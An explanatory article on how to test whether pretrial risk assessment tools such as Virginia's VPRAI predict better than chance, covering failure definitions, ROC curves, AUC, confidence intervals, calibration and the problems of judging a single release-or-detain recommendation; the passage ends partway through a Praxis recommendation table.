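# Measuring whether pretrial risk assessment tools beat chance, and why a release-or-detain recommendation is hard to evaluate

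## What a pretrial risk tool predicts and what it tells the judge

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a points system for estimating how likely a person awaiting trial is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them. An official looks up a few facts, mostly about the person's record and current charge, adds up the points and gives the result to the court, often with advice. Courts in much of the United States use such tools. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that the tools now in use rely mainly on older actuarial methods and very rarely on machine learning.

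Researchers can check whether a tool predicts better than chance by comparing its output with what released people went on to do. The check is easy to get wrong because "failure" has several meanings and one tool can produce several outputs. Virginia's tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), illustrates both problems. It has been in use for over two decades, and local agencies applied it to about 36,700 people in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

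### The bail decision

After an arrest, police in Virginia usually bring the person before a magistrate, who makes the first decision about release. If the magistrate holds them, a judge can consider release at the first court appearance or at a later hearing. Under the Code of Virginia's *Admission to bail*, the magistrate or judge must grant bail unless there is probable cause to believe that the person will not appear, or that their liberty would be an unreasonable danger to themselves, their household or the public. Bail here means release while the case is pending, with or without money.

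A person may be released on recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment up front. A secured bond requires cash, property or a bail bondsman before release. The judge can add conditions, and the Code of Virginia's *Release of accused on secured or unsecured bond or promise to appear* lists many, including curfews, drug testing and supervision by a pretrial services agency. Supervision can range from a reminder before each court date and a check for new arrests to a weekly meeting. Someone who breaks a condition may get stricter ones or lose their release.

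Detention means the person stays in jail. A judge can order it outright, but some people also stay in jail for the whole case because nobody has posted their secured bond.

Most defendants are released before their case ends. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) followed 72,439 adults who came before a magistrate or judge in 2023 on a new charge that could carry jail time. Of these, 57.9% were released on recognizance or an unsecured bond and 29.4% on a secured bond, while 12.8% stayed in jail until their case ended. Of those released, 83.2% got out within three days, and fewer than one in five were ordered to report to a pretrial agency.

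The risk tool is used partway through this process. State law directs pretrial officers to investigate people in jail awaiting a bail hearing and to give the court a report with recommendations. Most people whom the magistrate released straight away never receive a score, so the people scored are a selected group of those who went before the magistrate.

### What counts as failure

For the VPRAI's risk levels, Virginia defines pretrial failure as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Some studies also count people whose bail a judge revoked for a technical violation, which means breaking a condition of release, such as by missing an appointment or failing a drug test.

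The researchers who revised the VPRAI in 2016 used 14,383 cases that Virginia's pretrial agencies had supervised. Of these, 15.2% ended in some kind of failure: 4.0% involved a missed court date, 5.2% a new arrest, and 8.8% a revocation for a technical violation. The three rates add up to more than 15.2% because some people failed in more than one way. The figures imply that between 6.4% and 9.2% of the cases involved a missed court date or a new arrest, which is what most people would take "failure" to mean. More than half of the failures included a technical violation.

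The figures for each risk level have the same ambiguity. A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019) defines failure as a missed court date or new arrest, then gives a failure rate of 37.1% for level 6, the highest. But *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) & Praxis Overview* (Rose, 2018) breaks that figure down: 8.6% missed court, 14.2% had a new arrest and 24.1% had a technical violation. At most 22.8% could have missed court or had a new arrest, so the 37.1% must include technical violations. A judge who read it as the chance of flight or new crime would overstate that chance by more than half.

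Even under a narrower definition, reported rates can differ widely. The Department of Criminal Justice Services reported a 93% appearance rate for supervised people in fiscal year 2025, which implies that about 7% missed court. The Sentencing Commission found that 13.9% of everyone released in its 2023 group were charged with failure to appear. The gap is wider for new arrests, at about 4% in the department's figures and 18.6% in the commission's. The agencies counted different people and different events. The department's figures cover people who completed supervision, which lasted 116 days on average, and its 4% includes only those whose bail a judge revoked because of a new arrest. The commission followed all released defendants, supervised or not, for up to 15 months, and counted any new in-state arrest for an offense that could carry jail time. A tool could therefore look quite different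 depending on which agency's figures it is tested against.

In all of the figures above, someone who missed court because they could not get a ride counts the same as someone who left the state. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA) argues that "failure to appear" is too broad a label, since missed appearances are often unintentional or unavoidable.

### Score, level and recommendation

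The VPRAI has three layers of output. The first is a risk score from 0 to 14, based on eight facts about the defendant. In the current version, a pending charge and a history of drug abuse each add 2 points, unemployment at the time of arrest adds 1, and a current charge of felony drug possession, theft or fraud adds 3. The weights are rounded results from a regression on past cases.

The second layer is the risk level, which groups the scores into six bands. Suppose a defendant has a pending charge, a history of drug abuse and no job. These add up to 5 points, which puts the defendant in level 3. In the 2016 data, 14.9% of people in that level had a failure of some kind, including technical violations.

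The third layer is the recommendation, which comes from a separate table, the Praxis, that combines the level with the type of charge. If the level 3 defendant is charged with a non-violent misdemeanor, the recommendation is release with light monitoring. If the charge is a violent felony, the recommendation is detention. The estimated risk is the same in both cases, so the recommendation includes a judgment about which charges call for more caution. It can therefore predict poorly even if the score it is based on predicts well (or, in principle, the reverse).

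The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool, scores each outcome separately. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which provides guidance on the tool, explains that it uses nine factors to produce one scale from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Each jurisdiction then writes its own matrix linking the scores to conditions of release. Virginia is replacing the VPRAI and the Praxis with the PSA and such a matrix, and expects to finish by the end of 2028. In Virginia's version, the matrix is used only after the judge has decided on release, and neither the PSA nor the matrix includes a recommendation to release or detain.

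None of these outputs binds the court. Virginia judges must consider all relevant information, including the weight of the evidence, family ties and any alleged use of a firearm, and the defendant can appeal. Pretrial officers also have discretion. Rose reported that officers trained on the Praxis followed its recommendation 80% of the time, so their advice to the judge differed from the table in about one case in five. Anyone testing "the recommendation" therefore has to specify whether they mean the Praxis entry or the officer's advice, and distinguish both from the judge's decision.

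### Flags, failures and chance

Testing a yes-or-no output starts with a table of four cells. Call a person flagged if the tool's output is a recommendation to detain, or a "yes" on something like the PSA's violence flag. Each person was either flagged or not, and each later either failed or did not. The numbers here are invented, for 1,000 people whom judges released:

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
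|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 640 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The table requires outcomes for all 1,000 people, so all of them had to be out of jail, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have failed. These missing outcomes cause serious problems in real data.

This table gives four rates. The base rate is the share of the whole group that failed (200 out of 1,000, or 20%). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those who failed whom the tool had flagged (80 out of 200, or 40%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those who did not fail whom the tool had flagged (160 out of 800, or 20%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who failed (80 out of 240, or 33%).

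The TPR and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same 80 people in the numerator. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on the base rate. If the TPR stays at 40% and the FPR at 20%, but we count only new arrests, at the 5.2% rate of the Virginia cases, then out of 1,000 people the tool would flag about 21 of the 52 who have a new arrest and about 190 of the 948 who do not. The positive predictive value would fall from 33% to about 10%, although the tool would separate the two groups as well as before.

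Chance means flagging the same number of people at random. If 240 of 1,000 people are drawn at random, the draw will include, on average, 24% of the people who go on to fail (48 of 200) and 24% of those who do not (192 of 800), because selection doesn't depend on who will fail. The TPR therefore equals the FPR, and the positive predictive value is 48 out of 240, or 20%, which is the base rate. A single draw could easily include 43 or 53 failures instead of 48, so a small gap between the TPR and FPR in real data may be luck.

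The same holds for any number of names, from nobody flagged, when both rates are 0%, to everybody flagged, when both are 100%. A TPR above the FPR shows that a tool contains information. The invented tool has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 20%, so it does. A high TPR alone would not show this, since the clerk can reach any TPR by drawing more names.

Raw accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, is a much worse guide. The invented tool was right about the 80 flagged people who failed and the 640 unflagged people who did not, so its accuracy is 72%. A rule that predicts success for everyone uses no information about them, yet it would have been right about 800 people, or 80%. In the 14,383 Virginia cases, predicting that nobody fails is right 84.8% of the time, or 94.8% if only new arrests count as failures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about any rare outcome.

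Accuracy is a poor measure here partly because it counts both kinds of error equally, though wrongly flagging someone may put a harmless person in jail and failing to flag someone may lead to a missed hearing or a new crime. Flagging people also improves on the accuracy of predicting that nobody fails only when more than half of those flagged fail, because each flagged person who fails adds one correct prediction and each one who doesn't removes one. In the 2016 data, even level 6 had a failure rate of 37.1%, so no cutoff between the VPRAI's levels could have been more accurate than predicting that everyone would succeed, although people at level 6 failed about six times as often as people at level 1.

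## Drawing the ROC curve and testing the score against chance

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis captures differences between risk levels that accuracy misses. The ROC curve shows the TPR and FPR at every possible cutoff on a score, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks people no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means everyone who failed scored higher than everyone who did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

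The arithmetic is easy. Most of the room for disagreement lies in the choices that come before it.

### Choosing the outcome, the follow-up period and the sample

The outcome a tool is tested against can be broad or narrow. In the Pretrial Pilot Program's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), California's Judicial Council tested several tools against missed court dates, new arrests, arrests that led to charges, arrests that led to convictions, and violent arrests. Depending on the tool, 31.6% to 38.2% of released people had a new arrest, but only 8.8% to 11.7% had a new conviction. Arrest records are more complete than conviction records, but they include people whom prosecutors never charged. A conviction is better evidence of a crime, but it may come after data collection ends, and California's courts did not report all convictions.

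A broad outcome includes more failures, which makes the estimate more precise, but it can hide what the tool predicts. When Palm Beach County, Florida, adopted the revised VPRAI, Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2019) tested it on 11,269 released defendants in *Validation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised in Palm Beach County*. The score's AUC was 0.621 for any failure, 0.635 for technical violations, 0.598 for new arrests and 0.580 for missed court dates. Technical violations raised the combined AUC because they made up more than half of the failures and the score predicted them best, even though they matter least to the legal question of flight or danger.

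The follow-up period can run until the case ends or for a fixed time. California followed people from booking until the court had resolved every case tied to that booking. This matches the judge's decision, which covers the whole case, but it gives some people much longer to fail than others. In the California data, people who spent more days on release were more likely to fail. If high-scoring defendants also tend to have slower cases, part of the AUC reflects time on release rather than risk. Palo Alto University's *Validation of Pretrial Risk Assessments Used in Practice*, a summary of a 2021 study by Evan Lowder and David Wilson, notes that some people spend much of their case in jail before release, when they cannot fail in the community. A fixed window, such as six months on release, gives everyone equal time, but it misses later failures, and the analyst must decide how to handle cases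 that end sooner.

Requiring known outcomes can remove most of a sample. California's sample fell from 134,253 assessed bookings to 23,353 when it was limited to people who had been released and whose cases were over. The data covered only about 15 months, so requiring closed cases favored those that ended quickly. Virginia's 2016 sample contained only supervised defendants. An officer records their violations, but results for them may not apply to the unsupervised majority.

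### From a table of failures to a curve

The 2016 study is a convenient one to work by hand. Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance (2016), in *Race and Gender Neutral Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations*, tested the original VPRAI before revising it. The original tool had five risk levels rather than six, and "failure" here includes technical violations. Sorting the cases by level gives this table, which is one case short of the full sample of 14,383:

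| Risk level | Cases | Failed | Did not fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,661 | 77 | 1,584 | 4.6% |
| Below average | 2,691 | 229 | 2,462 | 8.5% |
| Average | 3,524 | 479 | 3,045 | 13.6% |
| Above average | 3,168 | 578 | 2,590 | 18.2% |
| High | 3,338 | 819 | 2,519 | 24.5% |
| Total | 14,382 | 2,182 | 12,200 | 15.2% |

Now move the cutoff down the table, starting from the top level of risk. If only the "high" group is flagged, the tool catches 819 of the 2,182 people who failed, a TPR of 0.375, and wrongly flags 2,519 of the 12,200 who did not, an FPR of 0.206. Adding the "above average" group brings the totals to 1,397 and 5,109, and so on until everyone is flagged:

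| Levels flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.206 | 0.375 |
| Above average and up | 0.419 | 0.640 |
| Average and up | 0.668 | 0.860 |
| Below average and up | 0.870 | 0.965 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Each row is an operating point. The ROC curve plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, with straight lines joining the points. The midpoint of the line between the first two points above zero is the expected result of flagging everyone in the "high" group and a random half of the "above average" group. Flagging people entirely at random gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A score beats chance if its curve lies above that diagonal, and all four intermediate points here do.

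The curve also gets flatter from left to right whenever each level has a higher failure rate than the one below it. If it steepens again, that is a sign that two levels are in the wrong order.

The area under the curve is the sum of vertical slices, one for each level, and each slice's area is its width times its average height. The first slice is 0.206 wide and rises from 0 to 0.375, so its area is 0.206 × 0.188, or 0.0388. The other four areas are 0.1078, 0.1872, 0.1841 and 0.1275. All five add up to 0.645, the figure the Virginia researchers reported.

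This is called the trapezoidal rule, and the *roctab* command in the statistics package Stata uses it. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve through the points. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, compared the two on 109 brain scans that a radiologist had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The straight lines gave an area of 0.893, and two ways of smoothing gave 0.905 and 0.911. A smooth curve makes sense for a radiologist, whose impression of a scan is presumably finer than a five-point rating. It makes less sense for a risk assessment tool that gives the court only a level, because the curve would describe finer distinctions than the court receives.

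### What the area measures

The AUC is also a probability. Pick one person at random from those who failed and one from those who did not. The AUC is the chance that the person who failed has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(failed person scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

We can see why by treating the ROC square as a grid. Each of the 12,200 people who did not fail has a column, ordered from the highest score on the left to the lowest on the right. Each of the 2,182 who failed has a row, with the highest scores at the bottom. Each cell is then one pair of people, which makes 12,200 × 2,182 = 26,620,400 pairs. The cells where the person who failed has the higher score all lie under the curve. The cells for pairs tied at the same level form a rectangle, which the curve crosses in a straight line between opposite corners. Half of the rectangle is therefore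 under the curve, which is why a tie counts as half.

We can count the pairs directly from the Virginia table. Each of the 819 people in the "high" group who failed outranks the 9,681 people in lower groups who did not, which makes 7,928,739 pairs. Doing the same for the other levels brings the total to 14,328,107, or about 54% of all pairs. Another 5,704,402 pairs (21%) are ties, and in the remaining 25% the person who did not fail had the higher level. Adding half the ties to 14,328,107 gives 17,180,308, and dividing by all 26,620,400 pairs gives 0.645 again.

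If a judge had two defendants from this sample, only one of whom went on to fail, picking the one with the higher VPRAI level (and tossing a coin for ties) would identify that defendant about 65% of the time. But judges see one defendant at a time and do not know whether that person will fail, so the AUC does not mean that the tool is right 65% of the time.

The count of 17,180,308 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which researchers use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. (The Wilcoxon rank-sum test is the same test in a different form.) Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, so researchers had a test of whether the AUC differs from 0.5 long before anyone drew ROC curves for risk tools. Like U, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every defendant's points would not change it.

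### The confidence interval and the test against 0.5

A different 14,382 people would have given a slightly different area. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is the usual 95% confidence interval. Hanley and McNeil give a formula. Write A for the area, F for the number who failed and S for the number who did not:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (F − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (F × S)

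Q₁ is the chance that two random people who failed will both outrank a random person who did not. Q₂ is the chance that a random person who failed will outrank two random people who did not. The standard error depends on both because the 26.6 million pairs reuse the same 14,382 people, so they contain far less information than 26.6 million separate comparisons would. In the Virginia table, Q₁ is about 0.501 and Q₂ is about 0.482. The standard error is 0.0061 and the interval is 0.633 to 0.657, which matches the published one.

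DeLong's method, the default in Stata, estimates the variance of the AUC differently. For each person who failed, it finds the share of non-failing people who scored lower. For each person who did not fail, it finds the share of failing people who scored higher. It then divides the variance of each list by the number of people in it and adds the two results. For Virginia this gives a confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.657, so the choice of method hardly matters here. An advantage of DeLong's method is that it can also compare two scores on the same defendants, where the errors are correlated.

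The interval's width depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which in pretrial data is nearly always the people who failed. In the Virginia case they account for about four fifths of the squared standard error, although they are only 15% of the sample. A large sample can therefore give imprecise results when the outcome is rare. Copp and colleagues had 11,269 defendants but only about 200 new arrests. Hanley and McNeil also give a shortcut that needs only the area and the two group sizes, setting Q₁ to A/(2 − A) and Q₂ to 2A²/(1 + A). For the Palm Beach score and new arrests, it gives an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.64, more than three times as wide as Virginia's.

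The same shortcut casts doubt on rules about minimum sample size. The Pretrial Pilot Program required more than 200 people before it would report a general validation. If 10% of 200 people fail, an AUC of 0.65 has an interval from about 0.51 to 0.79, which runs from barely better than chance to better than any tool in the review of six. A minimum number of failures would be a more useful rule. The formulas also assume that cases are independent, but validation samples often count bookings instead of people. Someone booked three times then appears three times, which makes the interval too narrow.

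The test against chance measures how unlikely the observed AUC would be if the score carried no information. U would then average half the number of pairs, and the AUC would average 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.0066 for these group sizes and ties. The observed AUC of 0.645 is 22 standard errors above 0.5, too far for luck in the draw of cases to be a serious explanation.

This finding is weaker than it may sound. In a sample this large, an AUC of 0.513 would also pass the test at the usual 5% level, yet it is too close to chance to justify jailing people. The confidence interval is better to report because it shows both whether 0.5 is excluded and by how much.

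### What grouping costs, and why old cases flatter a tool

Danner and colleagues also ran a regression on the same Virginia cases using the original tool's individual risk factors instead of its five levels. This raised the AUC from 0.645 to 0.666.

Grouping people into levels accounts for part of the gap. It leaves 21% of pairs tied, and each tie counts as only half a correctly ranked pair. A finer score could break some of those ties. If all other pairs kept their order, the regression would have to rank about 60% of the tied pairs correctly to raise the area to 0.666.

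Besides grouping, the two figures differ in whether they were measured on new cases. According to Rose, Virginia built the tool that produced the levels on cases from 1998 and 1999 and first validated it on cases from 2005. The 2016 sample ran from July 2013 to December 2014, so it tested the levels on new cases. For the regression, however, the researchers measured the AUC on the same cases they had used to fit its weights.

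Testing a model on the cases used to build it inflates the result, because the regression chooses the weights that best fit those cases, including any accidental patterns in them. Suppose the only "risk factor" is a random number assigned to each defendant. By luck, the people who failed will have slightly higher or lower numbers than the rest, and the regression will give the factor a positive or negative weight to match. The AUC on those cases can then never fall below 0.5, even though the number is worthless. With 100 failures among 600 people, the AUC would average about 0.525, compared with 0.5 on new people.

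A regression fits more chance patterns when it has more factors and fewer cases. In a sample the size of Virginia's, the random number would have an average area of only about 0.505. With eight real factors and 2,182 failures, the 0.666 is probably slightly inflated, but the two published areas alone are not enough to determine by how much.

The Palm Beach study helps separate the effects of grouping and refitting, because Copp and colleagues calculated three versions of the score on the same defendants. The published score had an AUC of 0.621, and grouping it into six levels lowered that by 0.010, to 0.611. Refitting the eight factors to the local cases gave an AUC of 0.645. That gain of 0.024 over the published score combines some inflation with a real improvement from weights that suit the county better.

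The weights mattered far more for missed court dates. The refitted factors reached 0.699, against 0.580 for the published score. The VPRAI adds 3 points for a felony drug, theft or fraud charge, but Palm Beach defendants with such a charge had about half the odds of missing court that others had. A pending charge adds only 2 points, but defendants with one had more than four times the odds of missing court. There were roughly 500 missed court dates and eight factors, so overfitting can explain only a little of the gap between 0.699 and 0.580. Virginia chose the weights to predict any kind of failure, and they predict missed court dates poorly.

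To avoid an inflated figure, an agency can set aside some of its cases before fitting the weights and test only on those, or rotate which cases it sets aside (cross-validation). This takes little effort and deals with overfitting, but the test cases still come from the same courts in the same years. Testing on later cases also picks up changes over time, and testing in another place shows whether the tool works there. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, federal guidance for agencies that use these tools, describes adopting an instrument from elsewhere and then tracking the outcomes of local cases. It warns that an agency may misuse a tool developed on a significantly different group of people.

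The revised VPRAI's six risk levels had an AUC of about 0.67 on the Virginia cases used to build the tool, calculated from the failure rates and group sizes that Rose reported. In Palm Beach, the same levels had an AUC of 0.611. Overfitting probably explains little of that drop. The two places had different defendants and kept different records (Palm Beach counted only new arrests within the county), and any of these differences could have lowered the AUC.

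### What the area leaves out

A score can rank people well and still give the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the match between the failure rate a tool implies and the rate that occurs. At level 6, where Virginia's failure rate was 37.1%, only 24 of the 125 people in Palm Beach failed, or 19.2%. The group is small, but the rate is still well below 37% after a generous allowance for chance. At level 1, Palm Beach's failure rate was higher than Virginia's, at 8.0% against 6.1%. A Florida judge who relied on the Virginia percentages would have expected people at the highest level to fail six times as often as people at the lowest, when they actually failed less than two and a half times as often.

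The AUC cannot detect this because it uses only the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. Checking calibration requires a separate comparison of predicted and observed rates at each level, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report a calibration measure. In Palm Beach, that comparison also showed that the failure rate stopped rising at level 4, at just under 20%, so people at levels 5 and 6 were no more likely to fail than those at level 4.

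The base rate doesn't affect the AUC either, since neither the TPR nor the FPR depends on it. This makes the AUC useful for comparing places with different failure rates, but the positive predictive value can't be worked out from it alone. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of its flags are correct when half of the group fails, 25% when a tenth does, and 10% when 3% do. Those figures seem to be based on a stricter cutoff as the outcome gets rarer. With one fixed cutoff, the share of correct flags would fall more steeply, from 70% to about 21% and then 7%.

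The AUC also averages over every cutoff, including ones no court would use. About a quarter of the amount by which Virginia's AUC exceeds 0.5 comes from the part of the curve beyond an FPR of 0.668, where a court would be jailing more than two thirds of the defendants who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Two tools can have the same AUC while one is better at identifying a small high-risk group and the other a small group at very low risk. Hanley and McNeil note that the AUC weights the two kinds of error equally and leaves out both how serious each one is in practice and the real mix of cases. A court needs all of this information to choose a cutoff, and has to get it from the individual points on the curve and the failure rates behind them.

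## Why a release-or-detain recommendation gives a single point

A court can choose the cutoff for a score, but a recommendation to release or detain has the cutoff built in. Suppose we treat the recommendation as a score, with "detain" as 1 and "release" as 0. A cutoff above 1 flags nobody, a cutoff of 0 flags everybody, and any cutoff in between flags exactly the people the tool recommends detaining. Flagging nobody and flagging everybody give the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), which every tool has, even a useless one, so the recommendation has only one operating point of its own. The same is true of the PSA's yes-or-no flag for violent arrest.

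Statistical software will still calculate an area from these three points. *COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025) plots Virginia's recommendation as a single point because the recommendation has only one cutoff. The paper also gives it an area of 0.496 and compares that with 0.668 for a model with a full curve. Both numbers are called AUC, but they are not comparable.

### The area under two straight lines

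Take the invented tool from earlier, with an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 40%. One straight line runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.4), and the triangle under it has an area of ½ × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.04. Another runs from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.8 wide and 0.7 high on average, which makes 0.56. The total is 0.60. For any two-valued output, the same steps give:

AUC = ½ × FPR × TPR + (1 − FPR) × (TPR + 1) ÷ 2 = (TPR + 1 − FPR) ÷ 2

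Among people who did not fail, 1 − FPR is the share the tool correctly left unflagged. The area is therefore the average of two success rates, one among people who failed and one among people who did not. Statisticians call this balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, equals 0.5 when the TPR equals the FPR, so it shows whether a rule did better than random flagging. But it depends only on the gap between the TPR and the FPR. A rule with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 25% scores 0.60, and so does a rule with an FPR of 75% and a TPR of 95%, though the second would jail fifteen times as many people who would have caused no trouble.

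A tool with only two outputs leaves many pairs of people unranked. The invented data contain 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one person who failed and one who did not. The tool flagged only the person who failed in 32% of pairs and only the other person in 12%. The remaining 56% are ties, because the tool flagged both people or neither. Counting each tie as half gives an area of 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60 again, so nearly half of the area comes from ties. With Virginia's five levels, only 21% of pairs were ties.

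### What the straight lines assume

As with the lines between Virginia's risk levels, every point on these two lines except the tool's own combines the tool's advice with random choice. A court could reach the middle of the second line by detaining everyone flagged and a random half of everyone else, which would give an FPR of 60% and a TPR of 70%. No court would jail people at random, so almost all of this "curve" represents policies that nobody would adopt.

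Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, objects to the lines because they suggest a range of choices when the predictor can achieve only one. The alternative is a staircase that stays at zero until the tool's FPR, jumps to its TPR and stays there until the right-hand edge. The area under it is TPR × (1 − FPR), which is the chance that the tool flags a random person who failed and does not flag a random person who did not fail, with no credit for ties.

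In an example with 169 people, a TPR of 59% and an FPR of 38%, Muschelli got an AUC of 0.604 with straight lines and 0.364 with the staircase. Most of the software in the comparison reported 0.604, as did Stata's *roctab* command, but Stata's *rocreg* command reported 0.364 for the same data. An analyst who used *rocreg*, and knew only that 0.5 is chance, would conclude that a useful predictor was worse than chance.

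Muschelli favors the staircase for outputs that really have only a few values. It avoids implying that a court can choose points in between, but it makes a poor test against chance. Flagging a random share q of people gives a staircase area of q × (1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is one half (a coin toss) and 0.09 when q is one tenth. A careful rule with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 5% would get 0.19, less than the coin toss, even though the rule is four times as likely to flag someone who fails as someone who doesn't. Reporting the TPR and FPR themselves is better, and Muschelli also recommends this for a two-valued predictor.

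The straight-line area can also hide an advantage of having more levels. Muschelli constructed a four-level predictor whose three intermediate points lie almost exactly on the lines of the two-valued predictor. The areas are nearly identical, but a user of the four-level predictor can choose among three cutoffs instead of having only one.

### What cutting a score in two costs

More often, extra levels raise the area, and merging them lowers it. The 2016 Virginia data show by how much. Suppose the five-level tool had reported only whether a defendant was above or below some level. Each possible cut would have produced a different two-valued tool:

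| Levels flagged | Share of defendants flagged | FPR | TPR | Area from this point alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.2% | 0.206 | 0.375 | 0.584 |
| Above average and up | 45.2% | 0.419 | 0.640 | 0.611 |
| Average and up | 69.7% | 0.668 | 0.860 | 0.596 |
| Below average and up | 88.5% | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.547 |

Using all five levels gives an area under the curve of 0.645. The best single cut keeps about three quarters of the excess over 0.5, and the worst keeps about a third. The defendants, risk factors and outcomes are the same in each case. The area shrinks because a single cut gives only one point, and the two straight lines joining that point to the corners of the plot run below parts of the full curve.

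Mbizvo and Larner (2021), in *ROC plot and AUC with binary classifiers*, found the same problem with tests for cognitive impairment. They analyzed one test with several categories and another with a continuous scale, then reanalyzed each using a single fixed threshold. They concluded that using a single threshold for such tests can underestimate their AUC.

The size of the loss depends on the shape of the curve. If the failure rate rises at every level, as it did in Virginia, any cut lowers the area. In Palm Beach County, people at levels 4, 5 and 6 failed at about the same rate, so merging those levels would barely lower the area. Merging two levels that are in the wrong order would raise it.

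If Virginia's recommendation had been "detain everyone in the high group", it would have been the score read at one cutoff. But its area would be 0.584, and a report that put this next to the score's 0.645 would make the recommendation look like a worse predictor. To reach 0.645 with the same FPR, the recommendation would need a TPR of nearly 50% instead of 37.5%, which means catching about a third more of the people who fail than the score does at that cutoff.

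### Comparing a point with a curve

A fair comparison sets the recommendation against a matching point on the score's curve, using the same defendants and the same definition of failure. Matching on the share of people flagged shows what each method achieves with the same number of jail places. Matching on the FPR shows how many failures each method catches for the same number of people wrongly flagged.

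Suppose a recommendation flags 30% of the 14,382 Virginia defendants, or 4,315 people, and 900 of them fail. The TPR is 41.2%, the FPR is 28.0% and the area is 0.566. Flagging the same number by score would include all 3,338 people in the "high" group and 977 from "above average". If those 977 are typical of their level, about 997 of the people flagged by score would fail, for a TPR of 45.7%, an FPR of 27.2% and an area of 0.593. The score's advantage is then 0.026, compared with 0.079 when the recommendation's 0.566 is set against the 0.645 under the score's full curve. Two thirds of the apparent gap came from comparing a point with a curve. If the two are matched on FPR instead, the score's TPR is about 47%.

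The 977 people are a hypothetical group used for the calculation. *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) shows that "above average" in the original VPRAI meant a score of exactly 4 points. Because everyone at that level had the same score, a court could not have picked out 977 of them without other information or a lottery. The comparison still measures how well the score ranks people, but a court choosing between policies would have to compare the recommendation with the cutoffs on either side of that level.

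Muschelli suggests instead comparing the two-valued predictor with the continuous one at its best threshold. This also compares two single points, but the score's threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known, while the recommendation's is already fixed. The "best" threshold may also be unusable. In the Virginia data, the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy flags 45% of defendants.

One operating point dominates another if its TPR is at least as high, its FPR is at least as low, and at least one of the two is strictly better. On the graph, the dominant point lies above the other, to its left, or both. On the Virginia cases, a rule with a TPR of 35% and an FPR of 25% would be a bad choice however a court weighs the two kinds of error, because flagging the "high" group catches more failures and wrongly flags fewer people. If two rules flag the same number of people from the same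 population, one dominates unless they tie, because each extra failure it catches means one fewer person wrongly flagged.

If two rules flag different numbers of people, one may not be clearly better than the other. Extending the cutoff from "high" to "above average and up" flags 578 more people who failed, but also 2,590 more who did not, or about 4.5 for each extra failure. Neither cutoff is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how many people a court is willing to jail unnecessarily to prevent one failure.

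This choice is implicit in the single-point area, which rises from 0.584 to 0.611 with the broader cutoff because it weights a percentage point of TPR and a percentage point of FPR equally. With 2,182 people who failed and 12,200 who did not, equal weighting makes one missed failure count as much as 5.6 people wrongly flagged. If only the 790 new arrests counted as failures, the ratio would be about 17 to 1. No judge or legislature chose these ratios, which depend only on the base rate.

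### How the Praxis reaches "detain"

So far, each recommendation has come from a cutoff on the score or an invented rule. Virginia's recommendation comes from the Praxis, which combines the score with the charge. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' instruction manual, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), sets out the steps.

The pretrial officer first checks that the Praxis covers the charge. It does not cover murder, manslaughter, attempts at either, probation violations, contempt of court or escape. People held only on these charges have no Praxis recommendation to test.

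The officer then picks the most serious of five charge categories that applies. The category "violent felony or firearm" includes any charge of possessing, using or making a gun, even illegally carrying a concealed weapon. If the current charge is failure to appear, the officer uses the category of the original charge and moves the defendant up one risk level.

Finally, the software looks up the cell for that level and category:

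| Risk level (points) | Non-violent misdemeanor | Impaired driving | Non-violent felony | Violent misdemeanor | Violent felony or firearm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–2) | Release | Release | Release | Release | Release, II |
| 2 (3–4) | Release | Release, monitoring | Release, monitoring | Release, monitoring | Release, III |
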